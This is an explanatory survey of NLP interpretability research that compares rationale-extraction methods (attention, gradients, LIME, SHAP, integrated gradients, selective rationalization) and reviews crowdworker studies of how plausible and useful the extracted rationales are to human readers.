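# Human studies of how plausible extracted text rationales seem

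## Rationales, extraction methods and plausibility

A text classifier is a program that assigns texts labels from a fixed set, such as positive or negative for a film review, or sport or business for a news report. Classifiers built on neural networks do this well, but nobody can tell why a given review came out positive by reading the millions of numbers inside the network. A common remedy is to show a rationale, the words or passages of the input text presented as the reason for the decision. The many procedures for selecting these words, called extraction methods, often select different ones. Since about 2018, researchers have shown people the resulting rationales to find out which ones make sense to them.

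Most of these studies tested three kinds of classifier. Convolutional networks (CNNs) detect short patterns of neighbouring words. LSTMs read a text word by word and keep a running summary. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, relates every word in a passage to every other word.

Take a review of twenty words that a classifier has labelled positive, and three rationales of four words each, in bold:

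- Scattered top-scoring words: The plot is thin and the opening drags, **but** both leads are **superb** and the ending **moved** me to **tears**.
- One contiguous span: The plot is thin and the opening drags, but **both leads are superb** and the ending moved me to tears.
- Random words: The **plot** is thin and **the** opening drags, but both leads **are** superb and the ending moved me **to** tears.

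The scattered words touch on both reasons for the praise but don't form a grammatical sentence. The span is ordinary English but leaves out the ending. Random words provide a baseline, because a method whose rationales readers like no better than random words has not made the rationales more plausible to them.

### The families of extraction methods

Most extraction methods begin by giving every word a saliency score, a number for its importance to the model's output. The source of scores that takes the least computation is attention, a component inside many networks that gives each word a weight and passes on a weighted average of the words' internal representations. Bastings and Filippova (2020) object in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that a word's representation may already include information from other words by the time attention weighs it. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention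 is not Explanation*, compared attention weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving words out, and often found no correlation. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the attention weights in trained classifiers and concluded that they predict importance only noisily. There is also more than one way to get scores from attention. BERT has many layers of it, each with several parallel "heads", so Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, had to pick a layer (the second to last) and average over the heads.

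Gradients measure how much the output would change if one nudged the numbers that represent a word inside the network. The size of the gradient has no sign, so a word that pulls toward "negative" can rank as high as one that pulls toward "positive"; multiplying the gradient by the word's own numbers (gradient×input) brings the sign back. Both versions fail where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). Moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, yet the gradient at 2 is zero and x gets no credit. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral baseline x′, moves in a straight line to the real input x, and averages the gradients along the way:

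scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here the average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so x gets a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works backwards through the network, but it uses fixed rules to divide the output among the units of each layer in turn, down to the words.

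LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs no access to the inside of the classifier. It makes many copies of the text with random words deleted, records the classifier's output for each copy, and fits a linear formula with one weight per word, counting copies close to the original more heavily. The weights are the words' scores. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which scores a word by how much adding it to the text changes the output, averaged over every order of adding the words. Suppose a classifier gives "not bad" a 0.7 chance of being positive, "not" alone 0.4, "bad" alone 0.1, and an empty text 0.5. Adding "not" first lowers the output by 0.1 and adding it second raises it by 0.6, so "not" scores 0.25. "Bad" similarly scores −0.05, and the two scores sum to the total change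 of 0.2.

Two attribution methods can disagree without either being wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, here 1 and 3, with a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients assign all the credit to the input with the value 1, while SHAP, which averages over the orders in which the inputs can be added, splits the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two answers "somewhat subjective".

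Another family builds the selection into the classifier. In the model of Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, a generator picks words from the text and an encoder predicts the label from those words alone. The two parts train together, without ever seeing a human rationale, on the prediction error plus a penalty:

λ₁ × (number of selected words) + λ₂ × (number of switches between selected and unselected words)

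In the film review, the scattered rationale has seven switches and the span has two, so a larger λ₂ pushes the generator toward spans. Jain and colleagues found this joint training unstable and split it into separate steps in a system called FRESH. One BERT model supplies saliency scores, a simple rule turns the scores into rationales, and a separate classifier trains only on the rationales.

A more direct method is to ask a large language model for its evidence. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024 preprint, since revised), Brandl and Eberle had four open-weight models (Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral) label texts. On most tasks, they asked a model to name the supporting words only if its label was correct. They also computed LRP and gradient×input scores for the same models. The highest scores often went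 to formatting, such as the marker that opens the input, which readers would not accept as a reason for a label.

### From scores to a rationale

Suppose a method gives "superb" a score of 0.40, "moved" 0.22, "tears" 0.15, "but" 0.14, "leads" 0.12, "ending" 0.08, "both" and "me" 0.03 each, "are" 0.02, and the other words after "but" 0.01 each. In the first half of the review, "thin" gets −0.20, "drags" gets −0.18, and the other words get zero. To turn these scores into a rationale, the experimenter chooses a length k and takes either the k words with the highest scores or the unbroken span of k words with the highest total.

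| Length | Top k words | Best span of k words |
|---|---|---|
| k = 4 | but … superb … moved … tears (total 0.91) | both leads are superb (total 0.57) |
| k = 8 | but both leads … superb … ending moved me … tears (total 1.17) | superb and the ending moved me to tears (total 0.91) |

All four rationales come from the same classifier, review and scores. The top eight words necessarily include the top four, but the best eight-word span shares only "superb" with the best four-word span and leaves out the actors. Ranking the scores by absolute value would instead select "thin", "drags", "superb" and "moved" as the top four words, an odd set of reasons for a positive label.

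Researchers must choose k, the rationale length, because the classifier does not determine it. Ribeiro and colleagues capped LIME at a constant number of words and left other values to future work. Jain and colleagues used the average length of the gold rationales (those marked by human annotators), rounded to the nearest ten percent of the text, and 20% where a dataset had none. For long film reviews averaging 728 tokens (words or punctuation marks), k was 30%, or roughly 220 tokens. In models that select a rationale before they predict, the length depends on penalties that the experimenter sets. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) describes a common version of the penalty that pulls the selected share of the text toward a level fixed in advance. When Jain and colleagues ran such models as competitors to FRESH, the models tended to select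 the whole text or none of it, so the team cut every rationale to the same k.

Length and form are therefore part of a study's design rather than part of the extraction method under test. A study that shows long spans from one method and a few scattered words from another compares layouts as much as methods. The effect is not small. In the user study of FRESH, people found random spans easier to read than the scattered words FRESH had picked.

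### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's prediction. Earlier papers often conflated the two.

If the film classifier had learned only that reviews containing "but" tend to be positive, "Both leads are superb" would be a plausible but unfaithful rationale, while "but" would be faithful but implausible. Real classifiers do behave like this. Ribeiro and colleagues trained one to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of unseen texts correctly. For one post, LIME returned "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are words from the message header. This rationale looks implausible, but it was informative because "Posting"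 occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

Plausible explanations that are not faithful are easy to produce. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a separate component that learns from human-written explanations to generate similar ones, and whose output can sound right whatever the classifier did. Bastings and Filippova cite work by Pruthi and colleagues, who trained models to place little attention on forbidden words while still depending on them for the prediction.

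To test faithfulness, researchers usually delete words and watch the model. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with gold rationales, defined two measures that later papers took up:

- comprehensiveness = probability of the predicted label given the full text − its probability once the rationale is gone
- sufficiency = probability of the predicted label given the full text − its probability given the rationale alone

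A faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness and a sufficiency near zero or below. These tests are imperfect because a text with words removed is unlike the model's training data, and the output may drop for that reason alone. Models that predict only from selected words partly avoid this problem, since the predictor cannot have used any other words. Jain and colleagues concede, however, that this does not explain why the extractor chose those words or how the predictor used them.

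Plausibility and faithfulness can rank extraction methods in opposite orders. On film reviews, with a classifier that combined BERT and an LSTM, DeYoung and colleagues measured how well each method's scores ranked the words human annotators had marked above the rest. Attention scored 0.417, simple gradients 0.385, LIME 0.280 and random scores 0.259. On comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness, LIME led with 0.187, followed by gradients at 0.142 and attention at 0.129. On the fact-checking dataset FEVER, however, LIME came first on both measures.

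### Three measurements under one name

Papers that report "plausibility" may have measured any of three things, and only two of them require showing a rationale to anyone.

The measure of plausibility that takes the least effort is agreement with gold rationales. DeYoung and colleagues compute a token F1 score, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the combined length of the two rationales. They also divide the number of shared words by the number of words in either rationale, and count a match only when the result is above 0.5. If an annotator marked the eleven words from "both leads" to "tears", the four-word span has an F1 of 0.53 and the four scattered words 0.40, and neither counts as a match on the second measure. The eight-word span from the same extraction method has an F1 of 0.84 and does match. If the annotator marked only "superb" and "moved me to tears", the four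 scattered words would score higher than the four-word span, with an F1 of 0.67 compared with 0.22. Brandl and Eberle prefer Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. Between language models and people, they mostly found values of 0.4 to 0.6 on English film-review sentences, but only 0.12 to 0.24 on climate claims, where agreement among the human annotators was itself only 0.36.

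Human ratings fit the definition of plausibility more closely than word overlap does. Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro (2022), in *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification*, call an explanation plausible if most people who see it agree that it explains the prediction well, and they warn that word overlap may be a poor measure of such judgments. Ratings also depend heavily on the question raters are asked. Jain and colleagues asked how easy the rationale was to read and understand, and a fluent span can score well on that question without supporting the label.

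The remaining measure is success at a task. In a test of human sufficiency, a person sees only the rationale and tries to give the correct label. In forward prediction, a person tries to predict the model's output, right or wrong. The two tasks have different correct answers when the model errs. If the classifier had called the film review negative and the rationale were "thin … drags", a reader would easily guess the model's answer but get the true label wrong.

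Users' success at a task is no evidence that the rationales are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its model is right and random punctuation when its model is wrong. Users would learn to distrust the output when punctuation was highlighted and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

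## Studies that show only the rationale and ask for the label

In studies of human sufficiency, a crowdworker sees only the selected words; the other words are removed or replaced with dots or black squares. The worker picks a label from a short list and usually rates their confidence. In some studies, the worker also rates how easy the text was to read. The worker does not see the classifier's answer.

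Jain and colleagues describe the test as putting a person in the place of FRESH's final classifier, which also sees only the rationale. The test is useful because a classifier can do well with rationales that mean nothing to people. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a selector that picks one comma from every negative text and one full stop from every positive text. A classifier trained alongside this selector would get every label right, but a person shown only the punctuation mark would have to guess.

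### One span or scattered words

For their user study, Jain and colleagues drew 100 random test items from each of two datasets. Movies contains film reviews labelled positive or negative. Each MultiRC item has a passage, a question and a proposed answer, and the task is to decide whether the answer is true. The rationales came from human annotators, random selection, the best version of Lei and colleagues' model, and the best version of FRESH. Random selection and the two models each produced both a single span and a set of scattered words. These rationales covered 30% of the text on Movies and 20% on MultiRC, or roughly 240 tokens of an average test review and just under 60 of an average passage.

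Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged each rationale for $0.24 an item. They had to be in the United States, but nobody tested their English. In the table, accuracy is the share of the 100 texts for which at least two of the three workers chose the correct label. Confidence runs from 1 to 4 and readability from 1 to 5.

| Rationale | Movies: accuracy | Confidence | Readability | MultiRC: accuracy | Confidence | Readability |
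|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | .99 | 3.44 | 3.82 | .87 | 3.50 | 4.16 |
| Random, span | .84 | 3.18 | 3.80 | .65 | 2.85 | 3.49 |
| Random, scattered | .65 | 2.09 | 2.07 | .58 | 2.56 | 2.39 |
| Lei and colleagues, span | .88 | 3.39 | 4.17 | .57 | 2.90 | 3.63 |
| Lei and colleagues, scattered | .84 | 2.97 | 2.90 | .66 | 2.45 | 2.19 |
| FRESH, span | .92 | 3.31 | 3.88 | .69 | 2.78 | 3.68 |
| FRESH, scattered | .87 | 3.23 | 3.63 | .65 | 2.60 | 2.50 |

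Readability depends mostly on whether the words form a single span. On Movies, choosing the random words as one span rather than separately raised the readability rating from 2.07 to 3.80. Replacing that random span with one that FRESH chose raised it only to 3.88. On MultiRC, the same two changes raised the rating from 2.39 to 3.49 and then to 3.68.

Accuracy on Movies depends on both the form of the rationale and how it is selected. Workers chose the right label for 65 reviews in 100 when shown random scattered words, and for 84 when shown a random contiguous span. Selecting with FRESH instead of at random raised the count from 65 to 87 for scattered words and from 84 to 92 for contiguous spans. Good selection therefore matters more for scattered words, probably because 240 consecutive tokens of almost any film review contain an opinion.

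The random rationale is an important part of the design because it shows that FRESH's gain is modest. Accuracy is .92 with FRESH's rationales and .84 with random spans of the same length. The gain would seem much larger if FRESH were compared only with blind guessing, which would give .50 because half the reviews in the Movies test set are positive.

On Movies, workers rated Lei and colleagues' spans the most readable, at 4.17 against 3.82 for the human rationales, but got 11 more labels wrong with the spans than with the human rationales. The annotators had marked the words and phrases that carried sentiment, so their rationales may have read like a string of excerpts, whereas a span is continuous prose.

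On MultiRC, workers did worse with Lei and colleagues' spans than with random ones (.57 against .65). The more common label is correct for 57% of the full test set, so a worker who always chose it would have done about as well. Yet workers were slightly more confident with these spans than with any other random or machine-selected rationales.

Jain and colleagues concluded that people do at least as well with FRESH's rationales as with those of other methods, and that they strongly prefer contiguous ones. The preference is clear on MultiRC but much weaker for FRESH on Movies, where even the scattered words scored 3.63. On MultiRC, people labelled only four more texts in 100 correctly with FRESH's spans than with random spans, a difference well within the confidence intervals for a sample of that size. Accuracy with human rationales was .87 on the same passages, so the passages contained the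 evidence and both systems often missed it. The underlying classifier was also weak, with an F1 score of .68 even when it read the whole passage.

The study also doesn't show which saliency scores suit readers best, because FRESH can use attention or gradients and workers saw only the best variant for each dataset. Workers' memory of earlier passages may also have affected their answers. For MultiRC, workers who had seen a similar passage before were instructed to use only the current one, so the same worker could evidently see more than one version of a passage.

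### A second question can reverse the ranking

Chang and colleagues had asked workers a harder question a year earlier. Their system, CAR, produces a separate rationale for each possible label. For the label "positive", one generator selects words from positive reviews, and another is trained to select words from negative reviews that look as if they came from positive ones. A discriminator is trained to tell the two selections apart. Selecting stray punctuation doesn't help the first generator, because the second can select it too, so the first has to find words that are much more common in positive reviews.

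They compared CAR with two other methods, and built all three on LSTMs. RNP is their name for Lei and colleagues' model, which makes one selection per text. POST-EXP takes a trained classifier and trains a generator for each label to find the words that push the classifier toward that label.

The workers, again from Mechanical Turk, saw 100 reviews from each dataset, with a black square over every unselected word. For Amazon reviews of books and electronics, they guessed the sentiment. For beer and hotel reviews, they also guessed which of three aspects the visible words were about, such as a beer's aroma or a hotel's location. These answers counted as correct only if both guesses were right. Random guessing would succeed one time in six. The rationales for beer and hotel reviews covered about a tenth of the text. The table shows the share of correct answers when the rationale was meant to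 support the true label.

| Reviews | Sentiment: RNP | POST-EXP | CAR | Sentiment and aspect: RNP | POST-EXP | CAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | .72 | .86 | .85 | .54 | .46 | .59 |
| Beer, aroma | .72 | .77 | .81 | .57 | .44 | .42 |
| Beer, palate | .61 | .70 | .85 | .50 | .35 | .68 |
| Hotel, location | .78 | .84 | .83 | .66 | .55 | .74 |
| Hotel, service | .87 | .89 | .93 | .71 | .76 | .78 |
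| Hotel, cleanliness | .88 | .84 | .96 | .40 | .24 | .52 |

CAR came first in five of the six rows when workers had to identify both the sentiment and the aspect correctly. The exception was beer aroma, where RNP came first and CAR last. For sentiment alone, the order was reversed, even though the workers and rationales were the same. Chang and colleagues suggest that comments on aroma often mix praise with complaint, so CAR ran out of suitable words and sometimes filled its quota with praise for something else. Workers identified the aspect correctly for 48% of CAR's aroma rationales and 70% of RNP's.

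The sentiment columns also favour CAR and POST-EXP by design. Both methods produce one rationale per label, and these figures use the rationale for the true label, whereas RNP has to find the relevant evidence without being given a label. Unsurprisingly, people judged words chosen to look positive as positive. A random baseline would have helped here too, but the study compares results only with the probability of guessing correctly by chance.

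In the other half of the experiment, workers saw rationales built to support the wrong label, and a method succeeded if the worker chose that label. The instructions warned workers that the rationales could mislead them. For instance, "This is not bad" might appear with a square over "not". Even so, CAR's rationales led workers to the wrong label in 68% of cases for beer appearance, 59% for aroma and 69% for palate. In one review with a positive rating for appearance, the rationale for the true label included "two inches of frothy light brown head". The rationale for the false label was "really light body like water", which isn't about appearance. Two rationales from one review can therefore support opposite labels, and each can be enough to convince the person who reads it.

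### How much text readers need

Longer rationales give readers more information, so a fair comparison holds length constant. The length chosen can also determine whether a method seems to work. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, built a BERT-based system called LimitedInk that selects rationales of any length the experimenter specifies. They took 100 film reviews that the system had classified correctly, drawn from the source of the Movies dataset, and extracted rationales covering 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of each.

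LimitedInk usually selects several separate pieces of text, so the random rationales that Shen and colleagues used as a baseline had the same total number of words and the same number of pieces as LimitedInk's had on average. Each review existed in ten versions, and a worker who saw two of them could have put the review back together. To prevent this, they divided 200 workers into ten groups and showed each group only one version of each review. They also replaced the hidden words with ellipses of random length, so that workers couldn't tell how long the review was. In the end, 110 people took part and completed 1,169 of the 1,400 planned assignments, each with five reviews.

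At 10% of the text, workers chose the right label 61% of the time with LimitedInk's rationales and 63% of the time with random ones. With longer rationales, they were more accurate with LimitedInk's than with random ones, and their accuracy with LimitedInk's levelled off at about 40% of the text. Shen and colleagues point out that most earlier work on this dataset used rationales of 10% to 30%.

LimitedInk's advantage over random excerpts came largely from negative reviews. When shown 50% of the text, workers correctly labelled 84% of the positive reviews with either kind of rationale. For negative reviews, they labelled 78% correctly with LimitedInk but only 63% with random excerpts, barely more than the 60% they managed with random excerpts of 20% of the text. The balance of labels in a sample can therefore change how large the advantage appears. In a sample of mostly positive reviews,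 LimitedInk would have looked little better than random excerpts.

The result at 10% supports only the claim "no better than random". Shen and colleagues report a significant difference between the two conditions (p = 0.02), but they coded "positive" as 1 and "negative" as 2 and compared the average answers. The difference therefore shows that workers gave a different mix of answers, not that they were right less often.

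The 40% figure is not a general requirement. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one dataset and one system, and in a later experiment with a different dataset and different methods, people often needed only five words.

### Seven saliency methods and a strict way of counting

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing*, compared seven sources of saliency scores for the same BERT classifiers. They used 100 film reviews from IMDB and 100 short news items from AG News, whose four labels are world, sports, business and science. The classifiers had labelled all these texts correctly. Crowd workers saw the 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 words with the highest scores, in their original positions, with a dot for every hidden word, and chose a label or "I don't know".

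The workers came from Lancers, a Japanese platform. They were reading in a foreign language and were allowed to look up words on a translation site. Lu and colleagues write that they nevertheless got better data from Lancers than from Mechanical Turk. As a check, members of their laboratory repeated 100 tasks per dataset. In 86% of the film tasks and 93% of the news tasks, they agreed with the crowd on whether the label was recognisable. Each worker saw a given text only once.

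Five workers judged each list of words. The text counted as recognised only if the correct label got more votes than every other answer, including "I don't know". Suppose two workers correctly choose "negative", two choose "I don't know" and one chooses "positive". The text counts as a failure because the correct label ties with "I don't know". A method's final score is an average over the five list lengths, with somewhat more weight given to the short lists because they are harder.

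| Method | IMDB: 5 words | IMDB: score | AG News: 5 words | AG News: 40 words | AG News: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 74 | 82.3 | 79 | 80 | 82.0 |
| Gradient | 75 | 79.5 | 65 | 77 | 72.9 |
| Attention, all layers | 66 | 78.5 | 73 | 80 | 76.9 |
| Attention, last layer | 53 | 66.9 | 56 | 81 | 72.8 |
| DeepLIFT | 52 | 53.5 | 61 | 77 | 68.1 |
| Gradient×input | 46 | 52.1 | 61 | 74 | 71.5 |
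| Random | 25 | 42.9 | 46 | 73 | 64.1 |
| LIME | 30 | 39.0 | 33 | 75 | 62.9 |

LIME's words scored 39.0 on the film reviews and random words scored 42.9 under the same rule, so LIME's words helped readers no more than random ones did. Although there are only two labels, 50 is the wrong baseline for these scores because workers could also answer "I don't know". If all five workers picked at random among "positive", "negative" and "I don't know", the correct label would win outright only 21% of the time (in 51 of the 243 possible sets of answers). If they all answered "I don't know", the score would be zero.

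This result may not apply to LIME in general, because Lu and colleagues ran every method with the default settings of a software library. For one negative review, LIME's top five words were "sense", "woman", "for", "about" and "couple". LIME shared between 28.3% and 29.7% of its top 40 words with each of the other six methods, and such uniform overlap would be expected if its selection were close to random. Gradients and all-layer attention shared 57.5% of theirs with each other.

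Lu and colleagues suspect that the weaker methods did worse because language models represent words as lists of numbers, which makes scoring a word more complicated than scoring a pixel. That can't fully explain the results, because integrated gradients face the same difficulty and ranked first. In IMDB results that Lu and colleagues collected from other papers, LIME did best on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the two word-deletion tests of faithfulness. Those runs may have used better settings, or LIME may find words that matter to the model but mean little to people. This experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

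The results at the top of the table are more reliable. Lu and colleagues report that integrated gradients, plain gradients and both versions of attention significantly outperformed random words on both datasets, while DeepLIFT, gradient×input and LIME did not. DeepLIFT, which passes credit for the output back through the network's units, shared 87% of its top words with gradient×input, so the two hardly count as separate entries. The order among the leading methods is less certain. On IMDB, plain gradients beat integrated gradients by one review when five words were shown.

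On the news items, the differences between methods nearly vanish as the lists get longer. Results range from 33 to 79 at five words, but only from 73 to 81 at 40 words, where random words come last by a small margin. The main reason is that AG News items average about 30 tokens in the version Jain and colleagues used, so a 40-word list will often be the entire text, whichever method produced it. LIME came last at five words but first at 30. Only the short lists test how well a method selects words, so averaging them with the long ones makes the methods look more alike than they are.

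Ten percent of an average review in the Movies test set is about 80 tokens, and at that length Shen and colleagues found LimitedInk no better than random text. Lu and colleagues got the right label for 74 of 100 IMDB reviews by showing workers only five words of each. The studies differ in their reviews, workers and ways of counting, but the contrast makes it doubtful that readers need any fixed share of a text, since a few words such as "dull" can be enough to identify the label if the method finds them.

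Showing more words sometimes made a review harder to recognise. With integrated gradients, 28 of the 100 film reviews were recognisable from a shorter list of words but not from a longer one, compared with 42 for random words and 54 for LIME. Workers recognised one negative review from five and ten words, including "problem", but not from 20 or more. Lu and colleagues call this a flip and attribute it to the power of single words to change the impression of a whole text. Differences between workers may also explain some of the flips, because no worker saw a text twice. Five different people judged each length, so some close votes would have changed regardless of the added words.

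Researchers still use this design. Nguyen, Rudra and Nejdl (2026), in *Cross-Modal Rationale Transfer for Explainable Humanitarian Classification on Social Media*, built a classifier that sorts tweets about natural disasters into five classes, such as infrastructure damage and rescue effort, and extracts one rationale from the text and another from the attached image. Twenty graduate students and researchers, in two groups of ten, each sorted ten text rationales into these classes. One group was right 64% of the time and the other 60%, and participants called the task difficult in about a quarter of cases. When they later saw the text and image rationales together, accuracy rose to 70% and 65%, although they had already seen the text rationales.

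With five classes, 60% is far above blind guessing. But the annotators saw no random words or text rationales from a rival method, so we can't tell how much the choice of words contributed to that result. Nguyen and colleagues did compare methods on images, where people identified the class from 74% of their system's rationales and 62% of a competitor's. They also had GPT-4 extract text rationales, but compared these only with gold rationales and did not show them to the annotators. Their own text extractor learned from human-marked rationales, which favours plausibility whether or not the selections are faithful.

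### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Readers may know the answer before they read the rationale. One MultiRC item asks for the only difference between a reflection in a mirror and the actual image, and proposes the answer "It is exactly the same". Readers can reject that answer without the passage. Workers in the FRESH study always saw a rationale with the question and proposed answer, so the study did not directly measure how well they could guess without one. Indirect evidence comes from the rationales made of random scattered words, which led to an accuracy of .58. Always giving the more common answer would yield about .57, so general knowledge cannot have helped workers much on average. It could still matter for particular questions, and belief bias would make a worker more likely to stick with a prior answer whatever the rationale contained.

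A rationale can also lead to the correct label by misrepresenting the text. Shen and colleagues describe a positive review in which "life-affirming" follows a "not". A short rationale kept the adjective and dropped the negation. A worker who saw it would probably give the correct answer, "positive", but because of praise that the reviewer never gave. This would still count as a success under human sufficiency. The wrong-label rationales in the experiment by Chang and colleagues show how easily the same kind of cutting produces a wrong answer, but when the answer is correct, accuracy alone doesn't show that the rationale misrepresented the text.

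The remaining weakness is that these studies score workers against the true label, although a rationale is supposed to explain the label that the model gave. Shen and colleagues avoided this problem by using only reviews that the model had classified correctly. Jain and colleagues drew their test items at random, and on MultiRC, where FRESH's best F1 score was .67, the model must have been wrong about many of them. A rationale that shows why the model erred can lead a worker to the wrong label, as with "thin … drags" in the film review, and so count as a failure.

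Lu and colleagues tested such cases separately, with another 400 workers and 100 misclassified texts from each dataset. With five words from a film review, recognition of the true label fell from 66 to 15 for all-layer attention and from 74 to 21 for integrated gradients. For random words it fell only from 25 to 19. Lu and colleagues take the general drop as a sign that saliency methods properly expose a misclassification. That is plausible if workers chose the model's wrong label. But the counts don't separate those workers from the ones who answered "I don't know", and a rationale that only confuses people doesn't expose a misclassification.

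For the 100 misclassified news items, five words from integrated gradients led workers to the true topic in 50 cases, compared with 15 for random words and at most 29 for any other method. These are good rationales by the standard of human sufficiency, but in those 50 cases they would have misled a reader about what the classifier did, because it had predicted a different topic.

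## Studies that ask for ratings or preferences

A person can guess the right label from a rationale and still think the rationale is a poor explanation. To learn what people think of a rationale, researchers usually show them the whole text with the rationale highlighted, along with the label. Some ask for a score on a scale, such as 1 to 5. Others show the same text twice, with highlights from two different sources, and ask which is better.

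### The wording of the question

Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, asked workers in which copy of a review the highlighted sentences "best support the overall classification". Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, showed people two heatmaps, with darker shading for higher saliency scores, and asked which was "better in explaining the prediction overall". Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *UNIREX*, asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how well a rationale aligned with the model's prediction.

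These similar questions can have different answers. Take the film review again: "The plot is thin and the opening drags, but both leads are superb and the ending moved me to tears." Suppose a classifier wrongly labels it negative, and the highlighted words are "thin" and "drags".

- Do the highlights support the decision? Yes, because they are the two complaints in the review. A rater needs only the text and the label to answer.
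- Do they explain the prediction? That depends on what caused it. If the classifier had reacted to the word "plot", the highlights would not explain anything. A rater can't see inside the classifier, so most will probably fall back on whether the words support the label.
- Are they what you would have marked? No, because a reader who takes the review as positive would have marked "superb" and "moved me to tears".

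None of these three studies asked raters what they would have marked themselves. Annotators do this when they produce gold rationales, but they mark the text that supports the true label. Chan and colleagues point out that this makes gold rationales a noisy standard for plausibility, since the explanation being tested is for the label the model predicted.

All three questions will usually get the same answer when the classifier is right, but they may not when it is wrong. Strout and colleagues noticed that, on reviews both of their models had misclassified, the model trained on human rationales tended to highlight sentences in favour of the wrong label, while the other model highlighted more sentences in favour of the correct one. Raters asked which highlights better support the classification would therefore prefer the model trained on human rationales, while raters asked which highlights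 are closer to what they would have marked would prefer the other model. Strout and colleagues call the sample too small to be conclusive, and their workers never judged these reviews.

### Choosing between two sets of highlights

Strout and colleagues tested whether a classifier that learns from human rationales also gives better explanations. They trained two CNNs on 1,800 film reviews in which annotators had marked the sentences that supported the label. Both networks represent a review as a weighted sum of sentence vectors. In RA-CNN, a sentence's weight is its estimated probability of belonging to a human rationale, which the network learns from the annotators' marks. AT-CNN uses ordinary attention and learns its weights from the labels alone. Each network's rationale was the three sentences with the largest weights, out of an average of 32 per review.

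Strout and colleagues showed Mechanical Turk workers two copies of a review, in random order, along with its label. Workers could pick a copy or answer "equal". All of them held the platform's "Master" qualification, and the researchers discarded the answers of anyone who failed a test question. At least two of the remaining workers had to agree, and three workers were enough to reach agreement on over 90% of the reviews. A separate comparison tested AT-CNN's selections against three randomly chosen sentences.

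| Comparison | First preferred | Second preferred | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| RA-CNN and AT-CNN | 43% | 20% | 36% |
| AT-CNN and random sentences | 57% | 16% | 27% |

RA-CNN and AT-CNN tied on 60 of the 166 reviews. RA-CNN won 68% of the other 106, a split that would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times if workers had no preference. Its win rate is therefore 43% if ties are included and 68% if they are left out.

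Strout and colleagues' examples suggest why workers preferred RA-CNN's highlights. AT-CNN often picked sentences that recount the plot, whereas RA-CNN picked opinions such as "the performances are absolutely breathtaking". This gain in plausibility is hardly surprising, because RA-CNN had learned to pick the kind of sentence that people pick. Workers could not judge whether its highlights were also more faithful.

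The "equal" answers are harder to interpret, because workers were instructed to choose "equal" both when the two models' sentences were equally good and when they were equally bad. The two models chose the same three sentences in only 1.2% of reviews, so a tie nearly always meant that workers were judging different sentences.

Ties also complicate the comparison with random sentences. In 43% of reviews, workers judged the random sentences at least as good as the ones attention had picked. But annotators had marked about 8 sentences in a typical review of 32, so three random sentences will include at least one marked sentence about 59% of the time. The 43% figure is therefore weaker evidence against attention than it seems.

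Mohankumar and colleagues found that an LSTM's internal representations of the words in a text are often so similar that shuffling the attention weights barely changes the output. They trained a "Diversity LSTM" with a penalty on this similarity, measured as the average cosine between each word's representation and the mean of all the representations, and compared it with an ordinary LSTM. On Yelp reviews, where punctuation makes up 11% of the tokens, the share of attention on punctuation fell from 28.6% in the ordinary LSTM to 3.1% in the Diversity LSTM.

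Fifteen in-house annotators, all computer science graduates, compared the two models' heatmaps on 200 items from each of four datasets. Yelp has reviews to label as positive or negative. SNLI has pairs of sentences to label by whether one follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. QQP has pairs of questions from the website Quora that may or may not be paraphrases. bAbI 1 has short artificial stories, each with a question, such as where Sandra is after she "went to the garden". Three annotators judged each item, and the majority decided. Annotators could skip an item if they could not make a clear choice, but they could not declare a tie.

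Besides answering the overall question, the annotators chose the heatmap that "highlights all the words necessary for the prediction" (completeness) and the one that highlights only important words (correctness). The table gives the share of items on which they chose the Diversity LSTM's heatmap.

| Dataset | Overall | Completeness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 72.3% | 64.9% | 89.5% |
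| SNLI | 62.2% | 67.7% | 61.1% |
| QQP | 88.4% | 88.2% | 92.1% |
| bAbI 1 | 99.0% | 95.8% | 99.0% |

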